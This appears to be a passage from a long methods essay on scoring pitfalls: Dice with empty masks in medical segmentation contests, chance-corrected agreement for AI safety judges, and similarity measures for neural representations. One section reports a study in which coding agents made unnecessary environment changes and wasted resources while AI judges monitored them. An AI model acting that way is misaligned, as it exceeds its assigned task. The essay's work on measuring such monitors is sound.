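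Of the 12,047 training images in the final phase, 2,669 show a pneumothorax, so 78% have an empty reference. An earlier phase of the competition had its own test set of 1,372 images. The counts in *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020) imply that 290 of these were positive, so a submission that marked nothing would have scored 1,082/1,372, or 0.789. *Weakly-Supervised Segmentation for Disease Localization in Chest X-Ray Images* (2020) reports a split of the labelled images consistent with these counts.

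The final ranking used 3,205 other images, whose masks the organisers withheld from participants. If 78% of those were also empty, a blank submission would have scored about 0.78. The winner scored 0.868, and the team in 308th place scored 0.776. On that assumption, dozens of teams with working systems would have scored higher by submitting blank masks.

False alarms could also determine rankings near the top. Each false alarm on a healthy image lowers the score by 1/3,205 of a point. Abedalla's system placed 13th with a score of 0.8608, 0.0071 behind the winner. Twenty-three more false alarms than the winner would account for that gap, even if the two systems outlined every pneumothorax equally well.

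Abedalla also reports an F1 of 0.63 for the same system, calculated over pixels, which gives no credit for a correctly blank image. The F1 comes from validation images and the mean Dice of 0.86 from test images, so they are not strictly comparable, but credit for blank images probably explains most of the difference.

The scoring rule also rewards a system for deleting small marked regions. Abedalla's system deleted any region below a minimum size, which Abedalla chose by trying several values on the validation images. For three of the system's four networks, the best minimum was 2,048 pixels in a 512-by-512 image, or about 0.8% of the image. For one network, this step raised the Jaccard index from 0.754 to 0.797.

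The median pneumothorax in these data also covers 0.8% of the image, according to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*. Deleting regions up to that size could therefore erase many real ones. It can still raise the average Dice, because removing the last stray mark from a healthy image raises that image's Dice from 0 to 1, while erasing a small, roughly outlined pneumothorax might lower its image's Dice by only 0.4. Abedalla does not report how many real cases the step erased. A small pneumothorax usually heals without treatment, so the harm may be limited, but doctors still need to know about it to monitor the patient.

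### Empty references that may be wrong

An empty reference can also belong to a patient who is ill. *USE-Evaluator* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) shows this with CT brain scans from 200 stroke patients and 156 patients with a suspected stroke that MRI later ruled out. Three neuroradiologists marked the damaged tissue in the stroke patients, and the reference kept only the areas that at least two of them had marked.

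Early strokes are hard to see on these scans. In one case the experts marked nothing, but the model marked an area that may have been a lesion. A Dice score would count the whole area as a false positive.

The reference was smaller than 1 millilitre in 192 of the 356 scans. Of these, 156 were from patients without a stroke, and the other 36 were from stroke patients with little or nothing marked. Majority voting can produce an empty reference even when every expert saw a lesion, because if three experts each mark a different spot, no spot has a majority.

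Dice is also hard to interpret for very small lesions. Ostmeier and colleagues calculated that a model that marks tissue at random has an expected score of 0.5 if the lesion fills half the brain and 0.02 if it fills 1%, so a low average may partly reflect small lesions. A blank output scores 0 if the experts marked a single pixel, but 1 if they marked none and the convention is that two empty masks score 1.

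Ostmeier and colleagues propose a volume threshold. Their tool excludes a scan from the Dice evaluation if either the reference or the output is below 1 millilitre, but it still checks whether the two fall on the same side of the threshold for every scan. The table compares their stroke model with a model that outlines one part of a brain tumour. The last row is my calculation for a system that always gives the more common answer.

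| | Stroke | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Median Dice | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Scans with at least 1 ml in the reference | 46% | 90% |
| Share of those scans detected | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Share of other scans correctly left below 1 ml | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy of detection | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy of a constant answer | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The two models have similar Dice scores but opposite faults. The stroke model missed a third of the larger strokes, and the tumour model raised false alarms on almost half of the scans with little or no tumour. A separate detection score shows both faults, but accuracy is a poor choice for that score because a program that reported a tumour in every scan would have matched the tumour model's accuracy. Ostmeier and colleagues prefer the area under the curve, which measures how well predicted volumes separate positive scans from negative ones. In their data, it was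 also more stable as the share of positive scans changed.

The threshold can also make the tool count a close match as a missed stroke. If the reference is 1.1 millilitres and the output covers 0.9 millilitres of it, Dice is 0.9, but the scan counts as a miss because 0.9 millilitres is below the threshold. The tool excludes missed strokes from the Dice evaluation, so the Dice score describes only the strokes that the model found and has to be read alongside the detection rate.

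Volumetric similarity, another measure in the study, gives two empty masks a score of 1 without a special rule. It is 1 minus the difference between the two volumes divided by their sum, with a smoothing term e added to the denominator, so two empty masks score 1 − 0/e = 1. Adding a smoothing term to the denominator of Dice, but not the numerator, gives them 0 instead. However, volumetric similarity ignores location, so a predicted lesion of the right size on the wrong side of the brain scores almost 1.

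### Guidelines and challenge rules

The most comprehensive guidance on choosing these measures is Metrics Reloaded, which a consortium of imaging researchers published in 2024. Podobnik and Vrtovec cite it for the convention that a pair of masks gets the best possible value if both are empty and the worst if only one is. They call this the most mathematically consistent choice. Mathematical consistency is a reason for software to follow this convention, but it does not show that a benchmark average should include the resulting scores.

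In line with the guidelines, Podobnik and Vrtovec suggest replacing an infinite distance with either the largest distance in the image or the largest distance found in any evaluation, and documenting the choice. The largest distance in the image seems safer, because the largest distance found can change whenever someone adds a worse system. They also warn that Seaborn, a popular plotting library, leaves out NaN and infinite values by default, so a box plot may show only the cases in which the system found something. They suggest evaluating detection and segmentation separately when empty masks occur, and they advise researchers to assign scores to empty masks themselves instead of relying on a tool's output.

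Competition organisers choose rules to suit the task. The TrackRAD2025 challenge asked participants to follow a tumour from frame to frame during radiotherapy. *Notes on empty predicted masks* (tom-julius, 2025) explains that an algorithm that marks nothing on a frame with a reference gets a Dice of 0 and a distance equal to the image's largest dimension. The organisers recommended avoiding this by repeating the previous mask, and supplied the code to do so. This is sensible when the tumour is known to be present, because its last position is a better guess than an empty mask. In a screening tool, the same code would repeat a false alarm on each blank frame that followed it.

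Organisers can also avoid the question by pooling the pixels of the whole test set before calculating Dice. A kelp-mapping competition did this, according to a reply in *Dice for empty images?*, where dmitryakonovalov had asked how it scored two empty masks.

A clear rule can still be implemented incorrectly. In *Update on Dice calculation in edge cases*, ezequieldlrosa (2024) told participants in a 2024 stroke challenge that the scoring library had applied its rule for special cases to ordinary cases as well. The error mainly affected weak results, sometimes reducing them to 0. A participant's feedback led to the correction, which changed the organisers' own example by only 0.0001. An average can therefore look almost unchanged even when the code has mis-scored individual cases.

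### What a correct blank is worth

Whether a blank segmentation deserves credit depends on how people will use it. A radiotherapy team outlining a known tumour has no use for one, but for some stroke patients a correct blank affects treatment. Ostmeier and colleagues explain that a scan with no visible damage favours a procedure to reopen the blocked artery. An evaluation for that use should reward a system for correctly finding nothing.

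The pneumothorax competition falls between these cases. SIIM says the competition's purpose is to prioritise patients for faster review and treatment. A correct blank prediction is useful because it lets a healthy patient wait, but missing a pneumothorax may delay urgent care, which is usually worse than reviewing a healthy scan unnecessarily.

The scoring rule implied a different balance. Let p be the probability that a scan shows a pneumothorax, m the Dice the system expects if it marks a real one, and v the credit for a correct blank. Marking the scan earns pm on average, and leaving it blank earns (1 − p)v. Marking is therefore better only if

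p > v / (v + m)

In the competition, v was 1. If m is 0.6, a system should mark a pneumothorax only if it is more than 62% sure that one is present. Even a system that draws perfect outlines should be more than 50% sure before marking one. If v were 0, a system should mark every scan with any chance of a pneumothorax. A hospital that wants to review every patient with at least a 10% chance of pneumothorax would need a v of about 0.07 if m is 0.6.

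Evaluators also need to know how common healthy scans are where people will use the system, and test sets are a poor guide to this. Ostmeier and colleagues added the 156 patients without a stroke to their data, so the share of these patients does not show how often doctors see them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* samples 432 positive and 432 negative images from the pneumothorax data, although only 22% of the full set is positive. Under the competition's rule, a blank submission would score 0.50 on that sample, compared with 0.78 on the full set.

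The proportion of healthy scans can also change which system scores higher. In the earlier comparison, System C left every healthy scan blank and had a mean Dice of 0.54 on scans with tumours. System D left 90% of healthy scans blank and had a mean Dice of 0.75 on those with tumours. If a correct blank earns 1, System D scores higher when half the scans are healthy, but System C leads by 0.90 to 0.87 when 78% are. System C overtakes System D once more than 68% of scans are healthy. If a correct blank earns 0.07, that threshold rises to 97%.

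Readers can make this calculation for their own setting only if researchers publish the two parts separately. *Open-Ended CT Volume Segmentation with Weak Supervision from Language* (2026) comes close. It reports Dice on the image slices that contain the finding, assuming the system detected all of them. For detection, it reports how often the system scores a slice with the finding higher than a slice without it. Neither number depends directly on how many empty slices the test set contains. To estimate false alarms, a hospital would also need the detection rates at the threshold it plans to use.

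## What agreement means when almost every label is the same

Researchers who use a language model as a safety judge often check it by comparing its labels with people's. If unsafe answers are rare, most of the agreement is on answers that both label "safe". A judge that labeled every answer "safe" would also agree with people on those.

### Four corrections for chance

Suppose an AI judge and a person label the same 100 transcripts. The person flags 5 as unsafe, and the judge flags 5 others. They agree on the 90 that neither flagged, so their observed agreement, po, is 0.90.

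Cohen's kappa compares this with pe, the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept the same label frequencies. Both raters say "safe" 95% of the time, so pe = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If both raters label every item "safe", the observed agreement (po) and the agreement expected by chance (pe) are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which scikit-learn returns as NaN.

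If one rater gives every item the same label and the other doesn't, kappa is exactly 0. When the judge labels every transcript "safe" and the person labels a share q of them "safe", po and pe both equal q. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, here 0.10. De is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from all 200. Ten of those labels are "unsafe", so De is about 0.0955 and alpha is about −0.05. If all the labels are identical, Do and De are both 0, so Do/De is 0/0 and alpha is undefined.

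Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two labels, so the formula reduces to 2po − 1, which gives 0.80 here.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "unsafe" labels from the two raters. With π = 0.05, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and that very uneven labels are a sign that few items were hard. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, AC1's estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, so AC1 never divides by zero. When both raters give every item the same label, PABAK and AC1 are both 1.

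Published tables do not always distinguish an undefined value from a real zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes. The raters agreed about 13 of 14 models on the first attribute and about all 14 on the second. Kappa can be 0 with agreement on 13 of 14, but complete agreement gives either 1 or 0/0, so the second zero is probably a replacement for an undefined value. Similarly, RCampus' *IRR Krippendorff's Alpha Data Quality Warnings*, a help page for software used to grade students' work, warns that the system returns a value for alpha even when all scores are identical and alpha is undefined.

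### Four results on 100 transcripts

The table adds three cases to the example. In the last one, the person finds nothing unsafe.

| Judge | Unsafe transcripts caught | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags five safe transcripts | 0 of 5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 5 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Flags all five unsafe transcripts and ten safe ones | 5 of 5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
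| Flags nothing, and neither does the person | none to catch | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

When five transcripts are unsafe, raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 are all highest for the judge that flags nothing. One judge catches all five but also flags some safe transcripts, and another misses all five and flags five safe ones instead. These two judges have the same raw agreement, but AC1 is slightly lower for the one that catches all five, because it uses "unsafe" more often and this raises AC1's estimate of chance agreement. Kappa and alpha are much higher for the judge that catches all five.

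Researchers often interpret kappa using a scale by Landis and Koch, which calls values above 0.80 "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. Using it for AC1 would mean rating the judge that flags nothing "almost perfect".

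### The prevalence paradox

Raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa when one label dominates. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990, according to *AdversaBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models. The paradox appears if the same judge labels three sets of 1,000 transcripts, each time catching 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the safe ones.

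| Unsafe transcripts | Raw agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Share of the judge's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.88 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.89 | 0.14 | 8% |

The judge recognises both kinds of transcript equally well in every row, so a kappa of 0.14 understates its skill. As critics say, kappas from test sets with different prevalence are not comparable. But the fall in kappa also reflects a real problem, because 11 of every 12 flags in the third set are wrong. AC1 rises slightly across the same sets.

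The dispute is partly about what reliability means. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes it as how far data can be trusted to represent something worth analysing. Krippendorff argues that data with little variation contain little information about this. If every label is "safe", we can't tell from the labels whether the raters read carefully and found no danger or didn't read at all.

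*Do not force agreement* (2016) objects that Krippendorff once treated reliability and agreement as synonyms but has since redefined reliability. If reliability means agreement, two raters who agree on every item are perfectly reliable. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints about kappa and alpha have grown since 2013, although they remain the two dominant measures.

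Krippendorff's sense of the word is the useful one for a safety judge, because developers want to know whether the judge would notice an unsafe answer. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) shows how little they can learn about this from agreement on one label. Five AI judges sorted prompts about malicious software into requests for code and requests for knowledge. In one collection, the majority called all 320 prompts requests for code, and average agreement was 98.9%. The paper treats kappa as uninformative there. The agreement figure is also uninformative about whether the judges can recognise a request for knowledge, because five judges that always answered "code" would have agreed on every prompt.

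### Judges that agree with people and miss the violations

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 200 runs by coding agents. Three people labelled each run, and their majority vote decided the human label. Two types of violation were rare: unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing unneeded packages, and excessive use of resources, such as repeating a failing command.

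The paper gives the agreement and kappa for each judge but not the number of flags. If every judge labelled all 200 runs and both figures use the majority label, only one set of counts fits, in which people flagged one run for changing the environment and three for wasting resources.

| Violation | Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Runs the judge flagged | Of these, runs people also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
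| Environment | Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 14 | 0 of 1 |
| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Environment | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 51 | 0 of 1 |
| Resources | Gemini 3 Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Resources | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Resources | DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 105 | 2 of 3 |

Claude would have an AC1 of 0.98 on both violations, although it caught none of the four cases. DeepSeek caught two, but it flagged more than half of all runs, so random flags would have done about as well and its kappa was 0.01.

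Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas largely to the prevalence paradox, and add that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs. The paradox is only part of the explanation. Claude's kappa was below zero because Claude and the humans flagged none of the same runs. If Claude had flagged the one environment violation as well as its three false alarms, its kappa would have been about 0.40.

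Four violations are too few to show that these judges miss most violations. The false alarms are better evidence, because people rejected all 24 of Gemini's flags. The researchers chose Gemini as their main judge, so the environment violation rates they report with it, which reach 53% of runs on one group of tasks, may be too high.

Kappa also separated the judges on a more common violation, failing to read the right files. Gemini agreed with people on 96.5% of runs, with a kappa of 0.85. Claude and DeepSeek each agreed with people on 85% of runs, but their kappas were only 0.08 and −0.01.

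Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six AI judges with each other in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. The judges answered six yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal. One group of 300 responses dealt with automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. On the English versions of these, the judges agreed about safety 73.8% of the time, but alpha was −0.04.

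This low alpha reflects a real dispute, because Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe and the other judges did not. Raw agreement can hide such a dispute. If one of six judges disagreed with all the others every time, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges (67%) would still agree.

The study also tested whether each judge gave the same answer when the response was translated into five other languages. Refusals were extremely rare in this group, and the refusal results show how unstable alpha can become.

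| Judge | Agreement across six languages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | blank |
| Command A | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 |

One odd label among 1,800 would produce an agreement of 99.89%. Alpha is exactly 0 when a single label differs from all the rest. Gemini's figures fit one odd label plus one response that it labelled a refusal in all six languages. That one response is enough to raise alpha from 0 to 0.86, and neither value is much evidence of how well a judge recognises refusals.

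Refusals were much more common among responses to requests about violence and other overt harms. The six judges agreed on 95.5% of the English labels for these responses, with an alpha of 0.90. In the first group, they agreed on 99.8%, but alpha was only 0.40. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers because raw agreement alone can greatly overstate consistency.

### When a low kappa matters less

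A low kappa can also come from a disagreement with few practical consequences. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had two experts in tax law rate a language model's summaries of Italian court decisions from 1 to 5. The paper reports AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for close ratings, and puts kappa in an appendix.

The two experts gave the form of the summaries identical ratings in 78.6% of 28 cases and never differed by more than one point. Kappa was −0.11 and AC2 was 0.98. Both experts rated the model's account of the outcome 5 in every case, so kappa was undefined and AC2 was 1.00.

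The average ratings fit one expert giving a 4 to four summaries and the other giving a 4 to two different ones, with 5s for everything else. This would explain the negative kappa, and it is the same pattern as in the 100 transcripts. The experts did not agree on which summaries were worse, so their ratings would be useless for finding the weaker ones, but they clearly agreed that the summaries were generally good. AC2 is high partly because its weights give a one-point difference about 94% of full credit.

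The same study shows that kappa can be higher when raw agreement is lower. The experts rated how general or specific the model's statement of each legal issue was. They gave identical ratings in only 64.3% of cases, but linearly weighted kappa was 0.40 because the ratings varied more.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, reported raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa. They were testing whether AI judges prefer answers that display citations, even when the content is no better. One part of the test required pairs of answers of equal quality, so two people checked 200 pairs. The two checkers agreed on 92% of them, with a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.918.

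Both people called the same 183 of the 200 pairs equivalent, and they agreed on only one pair that was not. If there were just two labels, kappa would be between about 0.07 and 0.10. The researchers mainly needed evidence that most pairs were equivalent, and the 183 pairs provide it directly. The low kappa would be a serious problem if they needed people to pick out the pairs that were not equivalent.

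Kappa would have worked on their most important set, which contained 100 pairs in which one answer was meant to be moderately better. The two people agreed on every pair, choosing the intended answer for 91 and another label for the other nine. Because they used more than one label, kappa would also have been 1.

### Why other studies prefer chance correction

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) chose kappa because of class imbalance in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, a study of how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. Four models answered 16 messages, and two people checked each answer against seven criteria, such as whether it validated a delusion. This gave 448 yes/no labels. The two people's kappa was 0.80, and they then settled their disagreements to create a reference.

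Three AI judges scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against that reference, and their majority vote scored 0.74. Reese and colleagues expected the judges to say "no" more often than "yes", and they considered kappa more robust to this imbalance than F1. Their study shows that kappa can be high when the rarer label is common enough and the judges recognise it, but they did not compare kappa with AC1, so it doesn't show which of the two is the better choice.

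A kappa calculated over several criteria together can be high even when the judge does no better than chance on each one. Suppose people label 90 of 100 responses "yes" on one criterion and 10 of 100 "yes" on another. A judge that labels every response "yes" on the first and "no" on the second has a kappa of 0 on each criterion, but a kappa of 0.80 over all 200 labels. The psychosis study also reports kappa for each criterion separately. The lowest value is 0.34, for one judge on whether a response embellished a delusion, and the highest is 1.00, for another judge on whether a response failed to suggest professional help.

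In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) also prefer a chance-corrected measure. They had automatic judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, and they switched from kappa to Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the two raters' combined label frequencies. They object that kappa's chance term adjusts for differences in how often the raters use each label, although the comparison should help reveal those differences. For the judge in the earlier example that flags nothing, pi is −0.03 and kappa is 0.

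When pi was above 0.80, the judge's score for a model was within 5 points of the human score. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement were more than 10 points off. The 90% must be an average over several models, because on any one model the two scores cannot differ by more than the share of answers on which the judge and the human disagree. The comparison still supports using chance correction to tell judges apart.

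### Measuring recall on the rare label

When people's labels are the reference, recall on the rare label measures how well the judge catches unsafe transcripts more directly than any of these coefficients. In the first three rows of the transcript table, recall is 0, 0 and 1. Recall has to be reported with the false alarm rate, the share of safe transcripts that the judge flags, because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall.

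If neither rater's labels are treated as the correct answers, researchers can compare the two sets of flagged items with the Dice score. For the person and the judge who each flag five transcripts, with none in common, Dice is 0 no matter how many transcripts they both label "safe". Like kappa, Dice is undefined if neither rater flags anything.

Estimating recall precisely also requires enough examples of the rare class. If a judge's true recall is 0.8, an estimate from five unsafe transcripts has a standard error of about 0.18, compared with 0.04 from 100. At a prevalence of 5%, people would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100 unsafe ones. A test set enriched with unsafe transcripts requires much less reading.

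Kappa from an enriched set does not apply to ordinary use, as the fall from 0.80 to 0.14 in the earlier table shows. Recall and the false alarm rate can carry over if the transcripts are similar. With recall r, false alarm rate f and an expected prevalence p in use, the share of flags that will be right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If researchers take unsafe transcripts only from those the judge flagged, the set will contain none that it missed, and recall will be 1 regardless of how many others the judge misses. They can look for missed cases by reading transcripts that the judge passed, or they can write new unsafe transcripts, though these may be easier to recognise than real ones.

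The set also needs ordinary cases so that false alarms can be measured. In the psychosis study, every message came from a simulated user with symptoms, and the researchers list the lack of controls as a limitation. Their kappas therefore cannot show how often the judges would object to a harmless answer to a user without psychosis.

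## Whether catching exact zeros is enough: comparing neural representations from few samples

A default value applies only when a formula gives exactly 0/0, and the software reports every other score unchanged. Relying on the default is unsafe for measures of representational similarity, because they can give unrelated networks a perfect score without dividing by zero.

These measures compare the activations of two neural networks, or of a network and a brain, on the same inputs. Researchers use them to study whether large models come to represent the world in the same way, which layers of a network resemble which parts of the visual cortex, and whether one language model was derived from another.

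Each network's activations form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit, or artificial neuron. The two tables have the same number of rows, m, but may have different numbers of columns. The fifth unit of one network need not do the same job as the fifth unit of the other, so the measures don't compare units one by one.

### Three ways to compare two sets of activations

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes three steps:

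1. Subtract from each unit's activations their mean over the inputs.
2. For every two inputs, multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the products. This gives an m-by-m table, K for the first network and L for the second.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two tables, ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² · ΣLᵢⱼ²).

CKA lies between 0 and 1. For example, if two networks have one unit each, their outputs on three inputs might be 0, 1, 2 and 0, 2, 1. After centring, these are −1, 0, 1 and −1, 1, 0. For each network, a table holds the products of its centred outputs for every pair of inputs. Only one entry is nonzero in both tables, and it is 1 in each. The squared entries of each table sum to 4, so CKA is 1/√(4 · 4) = 0.25. With one unit per network, CKA is the square of the Pearson correlation, which is 0.5 in this example.

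Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, calculates the distance between every pair of inputs within each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. In the example, the distances are 1, 2, 1 and 2, 1, 1, and their correlation is −0.5.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the average of these correlations. With one unit per network, there is only one pair, and the result is 0.5.

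### From one input to many

With one input, each unit's mean equals its only activation, so centring makes every activation zero and CKA becomes 0/0. A check for zero denominators catches this case.

With two inputs, centring turns each unit's activations into plus and minus half their difference. Let D be the squared distance between the two inputs' activations. The entries of K are then D/4 on the diagonal and −D/4 off it. L has the same pattern with its own D, and cosine similarity ignores scale, so CKA is exactly 1 unless one network gives both inputs the same activations, even when comparing a trained network with a table of random numbers. This is again the two-point correlation of +1 or −1, squared.

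CCA can also give perfect scores on much larger samples. After centring, each unit's activations over m inputs add up to 0, so the first m − 1 determine the last. A network with m − 1 linearly independent units can therefore produce any centred list of m numbers as a weighted sum of their activations. If both networks can do this, every correlation is 1. For 200 inputs, 199 independent units are enough, and layers of language models have thousands of units. Some correlations can be forced to equal 1 even in smaller networks. If each network has 120 independent units on those 200 inputs, at least 120 + 120 − 199 = 41 of the 120 correlations are exactly 1.

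*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is true of every measure that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations of a network's activations, not only CCA. When there are more units than inputs, such a transformation can turn almost any set of activations into almost any other, so the measure has to give them all the same score. CKA, by contrast, stays the same only under rotations and changes of overall scale.

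With two inputs, representational similarity analysis (RSA) has only one distance per network, so the correlation is 0/0. With three inputs, it has three distances per network, and if it correlates their ranks, a random ordering has a one in six chance of giving a perfect 1.

| Inputs | CKA | CCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/0 | 0/0 | no distances to compare |
| 2 | always 1 | always 1 | 0/0 |
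| 3 | averages at least 0.5 for shuffled inputs | 1 if each network has two independent units | 1 in one of six random orders, using ranks |
| m | averages at least 1/(m − 1) for shuffled inputs | 1 if each network has m − 1 independent units | m(m − 1)/2 distances |

The entries for CKA exclude networks with constant activations. The last two follow from a formula in Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They calculated the average CKA over all ways of shuffling one network's inputs, which breaks any real correspondence between the networks. It is

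√(P₁P₂) / (m − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ are the networks' participation ratios. A participation ratio is roughly the number of directions in which a network's activations vary. It is 1 if the activations all lie on a line and can be at most m − 1. In the three-input example both ratios are 1, so the average is 0.5. Of the six possible orders, two give a CKA of 1 and four give 0.25. The example's score of 0.25 is therefore below the average for chance, although someone who knows only that CKA runs from 0 to 1 might read it as slight similarity.

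### Constant activations and inactive units

When a network responds to every input in the same way, CKA is 0/0, but rounding can cause a check for exact zeros to miss this. Adding 0.1 ten times in double precision gives 0.9999999999999999, so the computed mean is slightly below 0.1 and centring leaves about 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. If two networks each have a single unit that outputs 0.1 for all ten inputs, each network's 10 × 10 table of similarities between inputs contains one tiny number repeated 100 times, and the computed CKA is 1.

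A unit that never activates does not affect CKA, because it adds 0 to every entry of the table K. But if a program first divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation, the inactive unit's activations become NaN. Every entry of K sums over all the units, so the whole table becomes NaN too. The standard CCA calculation has to invert a matrix, and an inactive unit makes that matrix impossible to invert.

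Inputs can be inactive too. Shi and colleagues scale each input's activations to length 1, which is impossible if no unit responds to the input. RSA has a similar problem if it measures distance as 1 minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, because that correlation is undefined when either input activates all units equally.

Programmers often prevent these failures by adding a small constant to the denominator, like the smoothing terms in overlap scores. An inactive unit or input then stays at 0, which is reasonable. The constant is riskier in CKA because that denominator scales with the fourth power of the activations. Suppose ΣKᵢⱼ² is 1 for a network. If every activation shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the sum falls to 10⁻¹². With 10⁻⁸ added to the denominator, CKA between the shrunken network and an exact copy of itself is 10⁻¹² / (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁸), or about 0.0001 instead of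 1.

### Why wide, unrelated networks look alike

The inflation at two and three inputs persists in much larger samples if the networks are wide. Suppose a network has 10,000 units with random activations of variance 1. Each diagonal entry of K is the sum of 10,000 squares, which is about 10,000. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products that are as often negative as positive, so its typical size is only about 100. According to K, then, every input is similar to itself and almost equally unlike all the others. A second, unrelated random network has nearly the same K apart from scale, so the CKA of the two is close to 1.

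For random features, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation. If the networks have d₁ and d₂ units, CKA is about

1 / √((1 + (m + 1)/d₁)(1 + (m + 1)/d₂))

The test compared two unrelated random matrices, each with 1,024 samples. One always had 1,024 features, while the other grew from 10 features to 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose steeply as features were added, even though the matrices were unrelated. The approximation gives 0.07 at 10 features, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. It cannot go much higher in this test because the first matrix stays at 1,024 features. The score approaches 1 only if both matrices have far more features than samples.

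Comparisons of language models usually use far fewer inputs than units. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to tell whether one language model derives from another. It reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random features with 200 inputs and 8,192 units, exactly as the approximation predicts. REEF, an existing method for tracing models, also uses 200 inputs and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated.

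Brain recordings also have few samples and many features, since experiments are expensive and each one measures many locations at once. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people who looked at pictures from 720 categories. They also used magnetic recordings of brain activity for 1,854 categories. Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched the pictures, the score fell only slightly for the scans and not at all for the magnetic recordings.

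The size of a brain region can also affect the comparison. The scans covered 997 locations on average in the primary visual cortex and 112 in a face-sensitive area of the left hemisphere. If the data from both regions were random numbers, the first would score about twice as high as the second against any network layer. A researcher could mistake the higher score for evidence that the layer resembles early vision.

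### The debiased estimator and its own gaps

The inflation comes from the diagonal of K, where each input is compared with itself. The debiased estimator starts from uncentred activations, sets both diagonals to 0 and adjusts the centring to match. If kᵢ and lᵢ are the row sums of the resulting tables, the top of the CKA fraction becomes

[ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − (2/(m − 2)) Σkᵢlᵢ + Σkᵢ Σlᵢ / ((m − 1)(m − 2))] / (m(m − 3))

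The two sums in the denominator change in the same way. The score can now be negative, down to −1.

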